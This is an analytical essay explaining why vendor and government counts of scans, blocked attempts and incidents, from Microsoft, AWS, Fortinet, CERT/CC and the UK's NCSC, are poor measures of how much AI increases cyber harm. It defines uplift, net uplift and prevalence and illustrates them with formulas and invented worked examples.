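# Why Counts of Detected Attacks Mislead About How Much Harm AI Adds

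## What does it mean for AI to add to harm, and what do attack counts record?

Security companies, governments and AI developers publish figures on cyberattacks. Some cover automated probes against machines on the internet, some cover break-ins that a victim confirmed, and others cover complaints to the police or money lost. Such figures are older than today's AI, and they are a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers, mostly because of how they are produced. Many readers have still used them that way since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

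One of the best-known counts comes from Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024), a post about its yearly security report that put criminal and state attacks on its customers at more than 600 million a day. The press soon linked the number to AI, as in Neowin's headline *Microsoft warns of 600M daily cyberattacks with rising AI sophistication*. Amazon's security chief went further and blamed generative AI "without a doubt" for a rise from 100 million to 750 million attempts a day, according to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*.

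We can learn very little about AI from Microsoft's count of 600 million identity attacks a day. According to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*, more than 99% of identity attacks (attempts to get into somebody's account) were password attacks, and Microsoft blocked 7,000 of those every second, or about 605 million a day. The headline number therefore seems to be roughly a count of password attempts that Microsoft stopped. (ITPro gives the 600 million as a daily figure in its headline and a yearly one in its text, but the arithmetic fits the daily one.) A blocked attempt takes nothing from the account holder, and we can't tell from the total how many of the attackers used AI.

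The same year's data on ransomware, where criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, support the same conclusion. ITPro reported that attempts rose 2.75-fold while successful encryption of victims' data fell threefold. The article doesn't make clear whether the threefold fall was in the number of successes or in the share of attempts that succeeded. If it was in the share, the number of successes fell by only about 8%. Either way, successes fell while attempts rose, so anyone who tracked only attempts would have got the direction of successes wrong.

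### Uplift compares two worlds

*Uplift* is the harm that occurs when attackers have access to AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can directly observe the second amount, called the *counterfactual*, because attackers do have AI, so every figure for uplift depends on an estimate of it.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) express the harm AI adds as the difference in expected yearly harm between the world with AI and a baseline world. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the expected harm of a success. They calculate this product for both worlds, subtract the baseline, and add up the differences across attack types. AI can change any of the three factors, and the factors need not move in the same direction.

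The harm AI adds is hard to estimate because it has to be measured against the harm that would occur without AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine attack scenarios and took most of their no-AI figures from statistics covering roughly the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. That was defensible in 2025 but becomes less so each year, since crime would have changed after 2023 with or without AI. Uplift may also be negative: in two of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was lower with the AI of the time than without it. The team attributed this partly to AI tools that would hinder skilled attackers more than help them, and partly to a quirk in how its simulated experts (language models playing the part) stated their uncertainty. The result is therefore weak evidence that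 AI reduced harm in those scenarios, but a definition of uplift still has to allow for negative values.

"Uplift" also has a related meaning, which causes confusion. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define *harmful capability uplift* as the gain in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They express it as a ratio, so if people with the model do five times as well on a test task as people without it, the ratio is 5. This measures what people can do in a trial, but the harm also depends on how many people attempt attacks, whom they target and what obstacles they face. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, similarly argue that tests of models' hacking skills omit most of what determines how often attackers would use a skill and with what consequences.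 AI companies' danger thresholds also differ in whether they measure added harm or capability. Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's 2025 cyberattack threshold as one about added harm, compared with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's 2025 thresholds as ones about what a model can do, with no comparison specified.

Comparing this year's attacks with last year's doesn't separate AI's effect from the effects of other changes. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked at phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over data or money, which seemed an obvious use for AI that writes fluent text. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domain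 names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that the work of writing emails was never what limited phishing, and they may be right. But the counts could look similar if AI had increased phishing while the loss of free domains reduced it by more. Rising counts are also hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an observed increase in attacks could come from AI assistance or from improved detection, and incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute it with confidence.

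*Prevalence of AI use* is the share of attacks in which attackers used AI, whatever difference it made. It is easier to estimate than uplift, though not easy, and people often quote it as if it were uplift.

Defenders also use AI. *Net uplift* is uplift minus the harm that this prevents, and it can be negative even when uplift is large. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a study from the AI governance research institute GovAI, leaves open the possibility that AI's net effect on cybercrime is beneficial. A developer deciding whether to keep a model away from criminals needs to know uplift, whereas a government that wants to know whether AI makes its citizens safer needs to know net uplift.

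### From attempt to loss

Suppose a criminal group tries to steal money from a furniture importer. At first, only the group knows about the attempt. Attackers publish very little, as Murray and colleagues point out, and what they do reveal is typically about their successes. The first thing needed to calculate harm is the number of attempts, but no register of attempts exists.

The first records come from machines. The group may begin with a *scan*, an automated probe that checks whether a machine or service is reachable or vulnerable, and the importer's equipment may log it. A security product may also raise an *alert*, a record that it flagged some activity as suspicious, whether or not the activity was an attack. The log entry and the alert are both *telemetry*, the records that sensors and security products generate automatically. The vendor's engineers influence what is recorded by writing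 the detection rules and choosing the unit of counting, and the importer does so by choosing which products to buy and which machines to put them on. One attempt can leave no record, one record, or several hundred.

A threat can appear to be growing or shrinking depending on the unit counted. Microsoft (2025) reported more than 100 trillion security signals a day and 38 million "identity risk detections", its term for one category of flagged activity. A year later, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 165 trillion signals and about 31 million detections. Signals had risen by about 65% while detections had fallen by 18%, and neither figure is a count of attacks.

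Alerts become an *incident* only when someone on the importer's staff, or a contractor, judges that they amount to a breach or a serious attempt at one. A firm with two overworked technicians will find fewer incidents than a bank with a night shift, even if both face the same attacks.

The importer's managers and lawyers then usually decide whether to tell anyone, and they have reasons to keep quiet. Murray and colleagues note that targets do not always publish information about attacks, because they fear for their reputation, and that they can only publish what they have detected. Sometimes the law requires them to report. Microsoft names the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and American rules for critical infrastructure among the measures that may oblige organisations to report within a fixed time. A new rule of that kind would increase the number of reports even if the number of attacks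 stayed the same.

Last, the damage has to be valued in money. Stolen money clearly counts, and the cost of investigation and repair probably does too, but the case for including next year's larger security budget is less clear. GovAI includes all three in its estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation. Anterola and colleagues compare this estimate with the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024, from 859,532 complaints, which they treat as a lower bound. The first figure is about thirty times the second, partly because it is a worldwide estimate that includes defence spending, while the second covers only losses reported to one agency, and partly because some victims don't report their losses.

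Not every attack goes through every step. If the importer's sensors miss the group, the first record of the attack may be a bank statement, and the telemetry will leave out the attack that did the damage. By contrast, most of the 600 million attacks Microsoft counts are attempts that reached a sensor and went no further.

### Two formulas with one factor in common

The harm from a given type of attack over a year is Anterola and colleagues' product in plain words:

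> Harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

A telemetry count for the same attacks comes about differently:

> Recorded count = attempts × share the sensors see × records per attempt

The formulas share only the first factor, so a change in the count reliably indicates a change in harm only if the other four factors stay constant or their changes cancel out.

In an invented example, each attempt that sensors detect creates one record, and each successful attempt costs its victim $20,000.

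| Case | Attempts | Share seen | Records | Success rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% | $20m |
| (a) More sensors | 1,000,000 | 40% | 400,000 | 0.1% | $20m |
| (b) AI improves targeting | 780,000 | 10% | 78,000 | 0.2% | $31.2m |
| (c) A busier year, with AI | 1,200,000 | 10% | 120,000 | 0.1% | $24m |
| (c) The same year, without AI | 1,150,000 | 10% | 115,000 | 0.1% | $23m |

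In case (a), the vendor has installed more or better sensors. It could truthfully announce that it detected four times as many attacks as last year, even though the attackers did nothing new and the victims' losses stayed the same.

Case (b) is more worrying, because the count falls by 22% while harm rises by 56%. Attackers with AI choose their targets better, so they make fewer attempts, but each is twice as likely to succeed. Something similar may have happened in practice. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Fortinet leverages threat intelligene to disrupt global cybercrime*, the security vendor Fortinet recorded a 22% fall in one kind of attempt and interpreted it as better targeting. Murray and colleagues define *volume uplift* as the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without, here 0.78, and *efficacy uplift* as the same ratio for the probability of success, here 2. Only volume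 uplift affects the count. Harm is multiplied by the product of the two, 1.56, because the loss per success stays the same. If nothing else changed, uplift in this case is $11.2 million.

In case (c), harm is $4 million higher than in the baseline year. But $3 million of that rise would have happened without AI, for example because more firms had moved their business online, so AI's uplift is $1 million. The telemetry grows by 20,000 records. AI accounts for 5,000 of them, but the count does not separate these from the other 15,000.

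Calculating net uplift also requires an estimate of the harm that would have occurred if defenders had gone without AI. Suppose this is $26 million in case (c). The defenders' AI then prevented $2 million of harm, and subtracting that from the attackers' uplift of $1 million gives a net uplift of minus $1 million. This result holds only if the two effects are independent. If the defenders' AI only stopped attacks that the attackers' AI had made possible, a world with no AI on either side would also have seen $23 million of harm, so AI still added $1 million in total. Measuring uplift before the defenders' AI takes effect ($26 million minus $23 million) and then subtracting the $2 million avoids this error.

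Prevalence appears in neither formula. Suppose AI wrote the messages in 80% of the baseline's million attempts, the share given in one much-repeated claim about ransomware, and that these messages replaced templates that had worked just as well. Attempts, success rate and loss per success are then the same as they would have been without AI, so harm is $20 million either way and uplift is zero. This assumes that the attackers don't use the time they save to attack more. If they use it to make 10% more attempts of the same quality, uplift is $2 million, and prevalence could still be 80%.

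A tiny prevalence can also go with a large uplift. Suppose the baseline gains one attack that costs the victim $5 million, by a group that could not have mounted it without AI. Prevalence is one in a million, but uplift is a quarter of all the harm in the baseline. Such groups may well exist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI's contribution to the recent growth in data theft appears limited, yet some of the attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without it. *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) describes the volume of attacks that AI orchestrates as still low, four months after the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion. That volume reflects the prevalence of one narrow kind of AI use and doesn't limit how large uplift can be.

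The example can include a row for the world without AI only because its numbers are invented. With real data, even the total is uncertain. GovAI's 90% confidence interval for the yearly cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the central estimate by a fifth, that would add about $100 billion a year, enough to reach the level of damage at which some AI companies say they would take further precautions. The interval is nine times as wide as that increase. GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete and ambiguous to detect such an increase directly, and that even an estimate made afterwards would need several kinds of evidence.

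## Why do counts of scans and blocked attempts move when harm does not?

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs MadPot, a worldwide network of honeypots, which are decoy systems used to watch whoever contacts them. *How AWS threat intelligence deters threat actors* (2023) reports that MadPot's sensors observed more than 100 million "potential threat interactions and probes" a day. About 500,000 of these, or 0.5%, went far enough for AWS to class them as malicious. The rest were contacts with a decoy that gave AWS no firm sign of bad intent.

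AWS published the same two figures again in 2024. That November, Amazon's security chief CJ Moses told the Wall Street Journal that the daily count of contacts had grown from about 100 million to 750 million in "six or seven months", a jump he blamed on generative AI. *Amazing.....the AI effect* (Bownds, 2024) reprinted the interview. Amazon had been giving out the 100 million figure since 2023, so the growth may have taken longer than Moses suggested. GZERO Media described the contacts as "attempted cyberattacks" on Amazon's systems. CRN's *Amazon Security Chief On Stopping 2.7 Trillion EC2 Attacks*, from about the same time, attributed the rise both to attackers' new technology, such as generative AI, and to the better tools AWS had built for detecting them.

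CRN also reported "hundreds of thousands" of malicious contacts a day. If that is right, malicious contacts at most doubled while total contacts rose 7.5-fold, so the malicious share fell from 0.5% to less than 0.14%. But CRN's sentence closely follows the wording of AWS's 2023 post, so the figure may not be a new measurement.

In June 2025 AWS reported that attempts to exploit known software flaws across its network had fallen by more than 55% in twelve months. Over the same period it had added hundreds of detections and decoy services (honeypots), which by themselves should have raised the count. AWS linked the fall to its improved defences, but also acknowledged "many factors outside our control". Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, said the honeypots had about a billion interactions a day (Runtime, *Amazon CSO Steve Schmidt*, also carried by The Stack). Capacity's *AWS urges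 'security-first' mindset as the AI threat landscape evolves* (2026) put the figure at about 750 million in May 2026.

| Published | What Amazon counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Contacts with honeypots | over 100 million a day |
| 2023 | Contacts that AWS classed as malicious | about 500,000 a day |
| Late 2024 | Contacts with honeypots | 750 million a day |
| Late 2024 | Blocked attempts to find vulnerable services on rented servers | nearly 2.7 trillion a year |
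| June 2025 | Blocked attempts to exploit known flaws | hundreds of millions a day |
| June 2025 | Blocked connections looking for exposed access keys | 167 million a day |
| May 2026 | Contacts with honeypots | about 750 million a day |

Only the honeypot contacts form a series. The 2.7 trillion figure works out to about 7.4 billion a day, ten times the honeypot count, because it comes from a different system that watches customers' servers. CRN reported that AWS had denied 27 billion attempts to find storage areas left open by mistake, but Amazon's Moses then mixed up the units and described this as 27 billion storage areas protected.

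Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. In June 2025 AWS said it had prevented over 943 million attempts to encrypt customers' files since a wave of such attacks began in late 2024. In 2026 it said it had blocked over 300 million in all of 2025. Either about 600 million attempts came in the last weeks of 2024, or AWS changed how it counts.

### What AI would have to explain

Moses attributed the rise to people without software engineers, who could now ask a computer to do the work. If so, the honeypot count should have risen as such people got hold of capable models, and kept rising as the models improved. But the published count stayed at 100 million from 2023 into 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out, and then jumped. In May 2026 it was 750 million again, although attackers had far better models than in late 2024.

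Amazon's staff may have been repeating old numbers. If so, the flat stretches mean little, and the jump is only the difference between two updates, so nobody can match its timing to developments in AI.

The exploit attempts fit this explanation less well. They fell by more than half over a year that overlaps with the months Moses was talking about. Newcomers using AI would presumably have tried to break into systems as well as scan them. AI could still have increased the attempts while AWS's defences reduced them by more, but in that case the fall doesn't support the AI explanation.

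Amazon has also published a figure that should have fallen if each internet address was being scanned much more often. In 2023 AWS reported that scanners found a new sensor within about 90 seconds, and that break-in attempts followed about three minutes later. If scans arrive at random, 7.5 times as many should have cut the average wait for the first one from 90 seconds to 12. Schmidt still gave the same two times when the count was about a billion. He may have been quoting the old measurement, but he also said that Amazon saw a similar level of scanning "many years ago", and that the change was in how fast break-in attempts followed.

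Schmidt also differs from Moses on AI. He said that attackers were using it but tended not to automate exploitation with it. He saw it mostly in phishing and other work where a message has to convince a person. But he agreed that AI lowers the skill needed and could make some attacks more numerous.

Better visibility explains the honeypot figures more easily. If Amazon improved its equipment, the count would jump and then level off, while the time to discovery stayed the same. AWS did say in 2024 that it had enhanced the sensors to detect attempts to exploit two newly disclosed flaws. Moses made a similar distinction about the governments Amazon had begun to track that year. He said they had not been "on the radar" before, not that they hadn't existed.

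AI may still have contributed to the rise. If AI had increased the traffic by 20% and better sensors had multiplied what Amazon saw by 6.25, the count would have risen 7.5-fold. To separate the two effects, we would need to know at least how many sensors were running at each date and what each one could detect. Amazon now launches roughly 10,000 sensors a day, according to Capacity, but we can't tell from that figure how many are running at once, or how many there were in 2023.

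### Fortinet's record year and the year after

Fortinet sells firewalls, and its annual reports draw on what they detect. Fortinet's *Global Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2025) put scans at 1.16 trillion, or about 36,000 a second, up 16.7% from 993 billion. The report lists AI among the attackers' advantages, but its chapter on scanning credits automation and widely available tools and doesn't mention AI. The publicity linked scanning to AI much more closely. Fortinet (2025) headed its press release "Record Surge in Automated Cyberattacks as Adversaries Weaponize AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Note 16.7% Increase in Automated Scanning Activity* followed the scanning figure with a remark by another company's chief executive that AI was helping attacks succeed.

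For the next year, *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (Torres, Santos and Manky, 2026) recorded 640 billion scans, 45% fewer than the year before and more than a third below the 993 billion of two years earlier. Brute-force attempts, in which software guesses passwords, fell by 22% to 67.65 billion, while attempts to exploit software flaws rose by 25% to 121.99 billion.

Torres and colleagues did not take the two falls as good news. They attributed the drop in scanning to "operational optimization" and the drop in password guessing to "efficiency gains rather than reduced threat activity". Fortinet's press release, which MEA Tech Watch reproduced, added AI: the 22% fall appears under the words "With AI, criminals work smarter, not harder". The 25.49% rise in exploitation attempts stands beside it, and the 45% fall in scanning is missing. (TechInformed reported all three changes together.)

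Fortinet presented a rise in attempts one year as a sign that attackers were using AI, and it presented a fall the next year as a sign of the same thing. An observation supports an explanation only if it is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false. If Fortinet would have blamed AI whether the count rose or fell, we can't use the count to judge whether AI was to blame.

AI could still raise one kind of attempt and lower another. Better targeting would reduce scans and guesses, and if AI also helps with the break-in itself, exploitation attempts may well increase. This explanation is plausible and fits the three changes of 2025, but Fortinet offered it after seeing the numbers. A test would have required writing down in advance which counts AI would raise and which it would lower, and adding a prediction that other explanations don't share.

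Fortinet's reading does contain one such prediction, that each guess is now more likely to succeed. Checking it would require dividing the number of accounts criminals got into by the number of guesses, but a firewall's count of attempts provides only the number of guesses.

There are other explanations, some of them in Fortinet's own reports. Torres and colleagues counted 4.62 billion logs of stolen login data on criminal markets, 79% more than a year earlier, and noted that these logs get criminals into systems faster than guessing passwords does. People who can buy a working password have less reason to guess one. Fortinet thinks AI also helped criminals steal the data, which may be true. Many exploitation attempts target old flaws. Two flaws, from 2017 and 2021, drew 38% of the 97 billion attempts in 2024, and Fortinet thought automated scanning probably caused the larger of the two shares.

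The 2026 report's closest measure of harm is its count of confirmed ransomware victims, which rose from about 1,600 to 7,831. If Fortinet collected both years' lists in the same way, the number of victims grew almost fivefold while scans nearly halved, and anyone who judged harm by the number of scans would have been badly misled. But a rise that large in a single year could also come from a more thorough search for victims.

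### What else can move a count

More sensors detect more scans, and Fortinet publishes total scans, not scans per firewall. If the number of firewalls reporting to it grew by 16.7% in 2024, the same rate as total scans, the average number of scans per firewall did not increase.

A growing customer base can't explain a fall of 45%, but a change in one large source might. In the 2025 report, a single tool for checking internet telephone systems accounted for nearly half of all detected scans, or up to 580 billion. The whole drop the following year was about 520 billion. Torres and colleagues do not list this tool among those that dominated scanning in 2025, though they still name telephone systems among the main targets. Most of the fall may therefore have come from fewer people running one program, or from Fortinet changing the rule that recognises it. The same tool could also explain the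 earlier rise, since a 40% increase in its use would have been enough.

Researchers who publish their methods have shown how much these counts depend on the detection rule. They often use *network telescopes*, blocks of internet addresses with no machines behind them, so any traffic that arrives is unsolicited. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these telescopes over the same weeks of April 2025. It counted a source as a scanner of many machines once the source had contacted a minimum number of addresses within a short window. In the same traffic at the largest telescope, a minimum of 2 gave over 1.2 million such scanners, a minimum of 25 gave about 47,000, or 96% fewer, and a minimum of 50 gave only 1,098. Some of the lost sources were reclassified as another type of scanner, so the total changed less, but a company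 that tracked only this category could report almost any trend it liked by adjusting the rule.

A few sources can also produce much of the traffic. At one of the five cloud providers where Kempen and colleagues rented addresses, a single network sent between 41% and 74% of all packets on the days it was active. That provider's count later fell steeply, mainly because the network stopped sending. *Merit Network Telescope* (2025), which draws on nearly twenty years of data, cites a finding that the few scans covering the whole address space made up more than 27% of scanning traffic. It also cites an older study that found a major surge in scanning after new tools made it easier, long before anyone could have used generative AI for it.

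Much scanning is harmless. Universities and security companies scan the internet to find exposed machines, often so that they can warn the owners. Sensors record these visits like any others. Kempen and colleagues identified 5.9 million connection attempts from well-known services of this kind at 336 rented addresses in less than three weeks. *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (2023), a study of 22 months of traffic to about 500,000 unused addresses, separates "acknowledged" scanners, which disclose their purpose, from those that never do. Vendors' totals seldom make this separation. Fortinet's 2025 count includes a commercial scanner which Fortinet says legitimate security teams also use. That scanner accounts for about 2.5% of detections, or some 29 billion records.

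Finally, counts rise as the internet grows. More machines, customers and traffic mean more contacts of every kind, so a count must be divided by a *denominator* to give a rate. Dividing by the number of sensors can mislead, because some sensors record far more scanners than others. Kempen and colleagues' telescope in the cloud recorded about 55 scanners per address, while the largest conventional one recorded 0.07. A company that moved its sensors into the cloud could therefore report a huge rise per sensor with no change in what attackers did.

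The age of a sensor may also matter. Cloud providers reuse addresses, and traffic meant for the previous tenant keeps arriving for a while. In Kempen and colleagues' data, daily traffic per address fell from about 1,000 packets to under 800 over the study. They attributed the fall partly to this leftover traffic fading and partly to the single noisy network. If leftover traffic also fades on Amazon's honeypots, launching thousands of new ones each day would keep the count higher than leaving the old ones in place.

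### Several sources, same period

Amazon and Fortinet both count attempts to exploit known flaws. Amazon's count fell by more than 55% in the year to June 2025, while Fortinet's rose by 25% in 2025 as a whole. If attackers' behaviour were the main cause of changes in these counts, different organisations watching at the same time should see similar trends. The two periods only partly overlap and the companies have different customers, but a reader could not have predicted one company's trend from the other's.

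Kempen and colleagues compared three telescopes over exactly the same weeks. The telescopes had more than 10 million addresses, about 65,000 and 336. Together they detected 941,000 scanners, but only 0.6% of these appeared at all three. Size explains part of this, since a slow scan may never reach a telescope with 336 addresses. But the cloud sensors also attracted scanners that didn't reach the others, and two sensors at the same provider in different countries shared more scanners than sensors at different providers in the same region. The study lasted less than three weeks, so it shows that sensors detect different populations of scanners, but not whether their trends agree over years.

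The best evidence on this concerns denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared ten datasets from network telescopes, honeypots and companies that block such attacks, covering 2019 to mid-2023. The team included staff from the security vendors Netscout and Akamai, so it had access to counts that outsiders rarely see. To make the series comparable, the team measured each one relative to the median of its first 15 weeks.

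Hiesgen and colleagues found "more differences than similarities" overall among the series. For attacks sent straight at the victim, four of the five long series trended upward over the whole period, while Akamai's went slightly down. Counts from the two telescopes in this group both rose, but the largest peak came in early 2022 at one and in spring 2023 at the other, even though the researchers had run the same detection method on both. For attacks relayed through other people's machines, all five series rose in 2020 and fell in 2021, which looks like a real change in attacks. After that they diverged, and in 2023 the counts from two honeypot networks of the same type moved in opposite directions.

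They also read 24 reports by 22 vendors, mostly about 2022. Most reported an overall increase, but F5 found 9.7% fewer attacks and Arelion reported a "dramatic" reduction. None of the reports explained clearly how the vendor had identified an attack or compared the counts with overall traffic, so readers could not tell whether attacks had grown faster than the number of users. Hiesgen and colleagues were most worried that some vendors picked the numbers that made attacks seem to be growing, and became vaguer when the data pointed to a decline. This is perhaps not surprising, since the vendors sell protection against these attacks, but it means that the published trends may be biased upward even where the underlying measurements aren't.

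Most of this period came before attackers could have made much use of generative AI, so it is a useful guide to how far such counts move without it. At one European internet exchange, the weekly number of direct attacks reached about ten times its starting level in 2020 and again in 2021, and about thirty times in 2023, with a drop in the second half of each year. That series was the most erratic, partly because it depended on when customers asked the exchange to discard traffic, so it isn't a good benchmark for Amazon's much larger network. Still, a count of this sort can rise sevenfold without a new technology causing the increase.

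In December 2022 and again in May 2023, police shut down groups of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, so Hiesgen and colleagues could also check the counts against events with known dates. Counts of relayed attacks dipped slightly in every long series after the first operation, but dipped in only some after the second. Neither operation had a significant effect on the trends. The sellers may have soon been back in business, as they often are, or the counts may have been too noisy to show the loss. AI's effect would be harder to find in the same data, because it has no single starting date and would probably build up over years.

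## Why do official incident totals jump and fall?

Official incident totals depend on people noticing a problem, judging that it matters and reporting it. That should make them less noisy than a vendor's count of scans, but they can still jump or fall because people's judgment and the reporting rules change from year to year. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, the first computer emergency response team, had both problems long before generative AI. The US defense research agency DARPA set it up to help organisations deal with attacks in November 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted the early internet.

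### How the first response team gave up counting

CDRinfo's *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004* (2004) reprinted the center's full series of annual incident totals. The center recorded 6 incidents in 1988, when it had existed for less than two months, and 132 in its first full year. The annual total reached 2,340 in 1994, barely changed for two years and fell in 1997. It then rose sharply, and 2003 alone accounts for 43% of all the incidents the center recorded in its first sixteen years.

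| Year | Incidents | Emails handled | Emails per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 132 | 2,869 | 21.7 |
| 1994 | 2,340 | 29,580 | 12.6 |
| 1998 | 3,734 | 41,871 | 11.2 |
| 1999 | 9,859 | 34,612 | 3.5 |
| 2000 | 21,756 | 56,365 | 2.6 |
| 2001 | 52,658 | 118,907 | 2.3 |
| 2003 | 137,529 | 542,754 | 3.9 |

Judging by the last column, which is calculated from the other two, "incident" seems not to have meant the same thing in 2001 as in 1994. The center handled at least 11 emails per incident each year through 1998, and no more than 4 from 1999 on. Perhaps the typical incident had become more trivial, or perhaps staff had begun to log separately what they would once have grouped as one incident. The 1999 email figure is marked with an asterisk, which may mean the center counted emails differently that year, and that could explain part of the drop in the ratio. At the 1998 ratio, the 1999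 emails would correspond to about 3,100 incidents, fewer than in 1998.

When the center's incident total rose 2.4-fold in 2001, one of its analysts, Chad Dougherty, attributed the rise mainly to greater sensitivity and "an increased awareness as to what constitutes an incident" (Olavsrud, 2002, *CERT*). Attacks may well have become worse too, since Dougherty also mentioned more large outbreaks of malicious software that year and thought intruders were becoming more sophisticated.

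Olavsrud noted that a single incident could involve one site or thousands and could go on for a long time. Under that rule, a worm that infects ten thousand companies may add only one to the total, while ten thousand unrelated minor incidents add ten thousand. The total could therefore fall in a year when damage rose, because more of the damage came from a few big outbreaks.

Publicity probably affected the totals too. CERT/CC (2017), a reissue of the center's annual report for 2003, records nearly 70 press and broadcast interviews about one worm, Blaster, and more than 400 publications that mentioned the center in connection with it. System administrators who read about a worm check their machines for it, and some then report what they find.

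In 2004 the center stopped publishing the number of incidents. In a note that CDRinfo reprinted, it explained that automated attack tools had made attacks so common that the count provided little information about their scope and impact. It planned to work with others on better measures, such as a survey on electronic crime. Ordinary automation had been enough to make the count a poor measure of harm. If a series with the same shape had started in 2019, many people would now be citing it as proof of how much AI helps attackers.

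### What one researcher recovered from the same files

The center's records were more useful than its totals. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, used its records for those seven years to classify 4,299 incidents by the attackers, their tools, the access they gained and the results. The center's published totals for the same years add up to 7,649. Removing false alarms and merging records that belonged together would both lower the number, though they may not explain the whole gap. Anyone who compared one year's published total with another year's recount would have mistaken the change in counting method for a large fall in incidents.

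Howard also divided the incident totals by the size of the internet. The published totals grew eighteenfold between 1989 and 1995, but the internet grew so fast that every kind of incident except denial-of-service attacks generally became rarer relative to its size. An individual user was therefore safer by the end of that period. A typical machine was involved in an incident about once every 45 years. Total harm may still have risen, because a lower rate across many more machines can add up to more damage.

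He also estimated how many incidents went unreported. He used one site that had reported all of its incidents as a benchmark for the others, along with two US military bodies' estimates of how often attacks on their systems were reported. For incidents that lasted longer and involved more sites than average, he estimated that the center heard of about one in 2.6, so better reporting alone could have raised the count substantially.

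For the most severe incidents, he put the chance that the center never heard of them at 4% or less. Most of these were long break-ins that affected dozens of sites, so many people could have reported each one. If an incident involves 62 sites and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is about 4%. When criminals extort a single company today, there may be nobody else to report it if the managers keep quiet, so his figure for severe incidents can't be applied to modern ransomware.

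Work like Howard's could show whether a particular type of attack is becoming more common once we adjust for reporting and growth. It couldn't show how much of the increase AI caused, but it would rule out two of the other explanations.

### A 60% fall by redefinition

US federal agencies reported about 77,000 incidents in fiscal year 2015 and about 31,000 in 2016. The total fell because the reporting rules changed. Agencies no longer had to report mere scans and probes, or incidents that didn't involve computers, such as misplaced papers.

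The new definition was better, but because of the change we can't compare the 2015 and 2016 totals to see whether real break-ins rose or fell. To find out, somebody would have to recount one year's incidents under both sets of rules. Statisticians do this routinely when they revise a price index, and an agency that keeps its old case files could do the same. Without such a recount, a 60% drop in the reported total could easily hide a real increase of a fifth, from AI or anything else.

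### What severity tiers fix

Another remedy is to grade incidents by severity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses six categories. The lowest covers attacks on individuals, which local police handle, according to *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*. The top three count as "nationally significant", which means they cause sustained disruption to essential services or affect national security, according to law firm Slaughter and May's *Same warnings, same threats, bigger consequences*.

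A count of these incidents can't balloon because someone installed more sensors or because a scanner became popular. It is still far from steady:

| Year to August | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The 2025 figure got a lot of attention. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*, an article on that year's review, called it a "130% spike" and the highest number ever, and CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* led with such incidents having become a weekly occurrence. Yet the NCSC had handled one incident fewer than the year before. The whole rise came from the share that it placed in the top three categories. (*NCSC demands action* mistook that share for the growth rate and reported a rise of 48%.)

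A year later the number had fallen by 61%, to below its 2024 level. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) also shows that the agency received 1,831 reports, up 6% from 1,727 the previous year. At the same agency in the same year, reports rose slightly, cases needing support fell by a fifth, and the most serious cases fell by more than half. A writer could therefore cite an official figure to argue either that cyberattacks were rising or that they were falling.

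Chance alone can't explain swings from 89 to 204 and then down to 80 if the incidents were independent of one another. But some may have been linked, because a single flaw in popular software can expose dozens of organisations at once, and a few campaigns exploiting such flaws could sharply raise a year's total. The NCSC's staff may also have graded incidents more strictly in some years than in others. AI doesn't explain the pattern well by itself, because attackers had more capable models in the year when the count fell. But AI could have made some of the 80 attacks possible while other causes reduced the rest.

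Chance has a larger effect on counts of the most serious incidents because there are fewer of them. "Highly significant" incidents, the second-highest category, rose from 12 to 18 in 2025. If such incidents happened at random at a steady average of 15 a year, the counts for two consecutive years would differ by six or more about three times in ten. These numbers are therefore too small to support Jarnecki's interpretation, in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, that the rise is a sign government efforts might be falling short, though he could be right.

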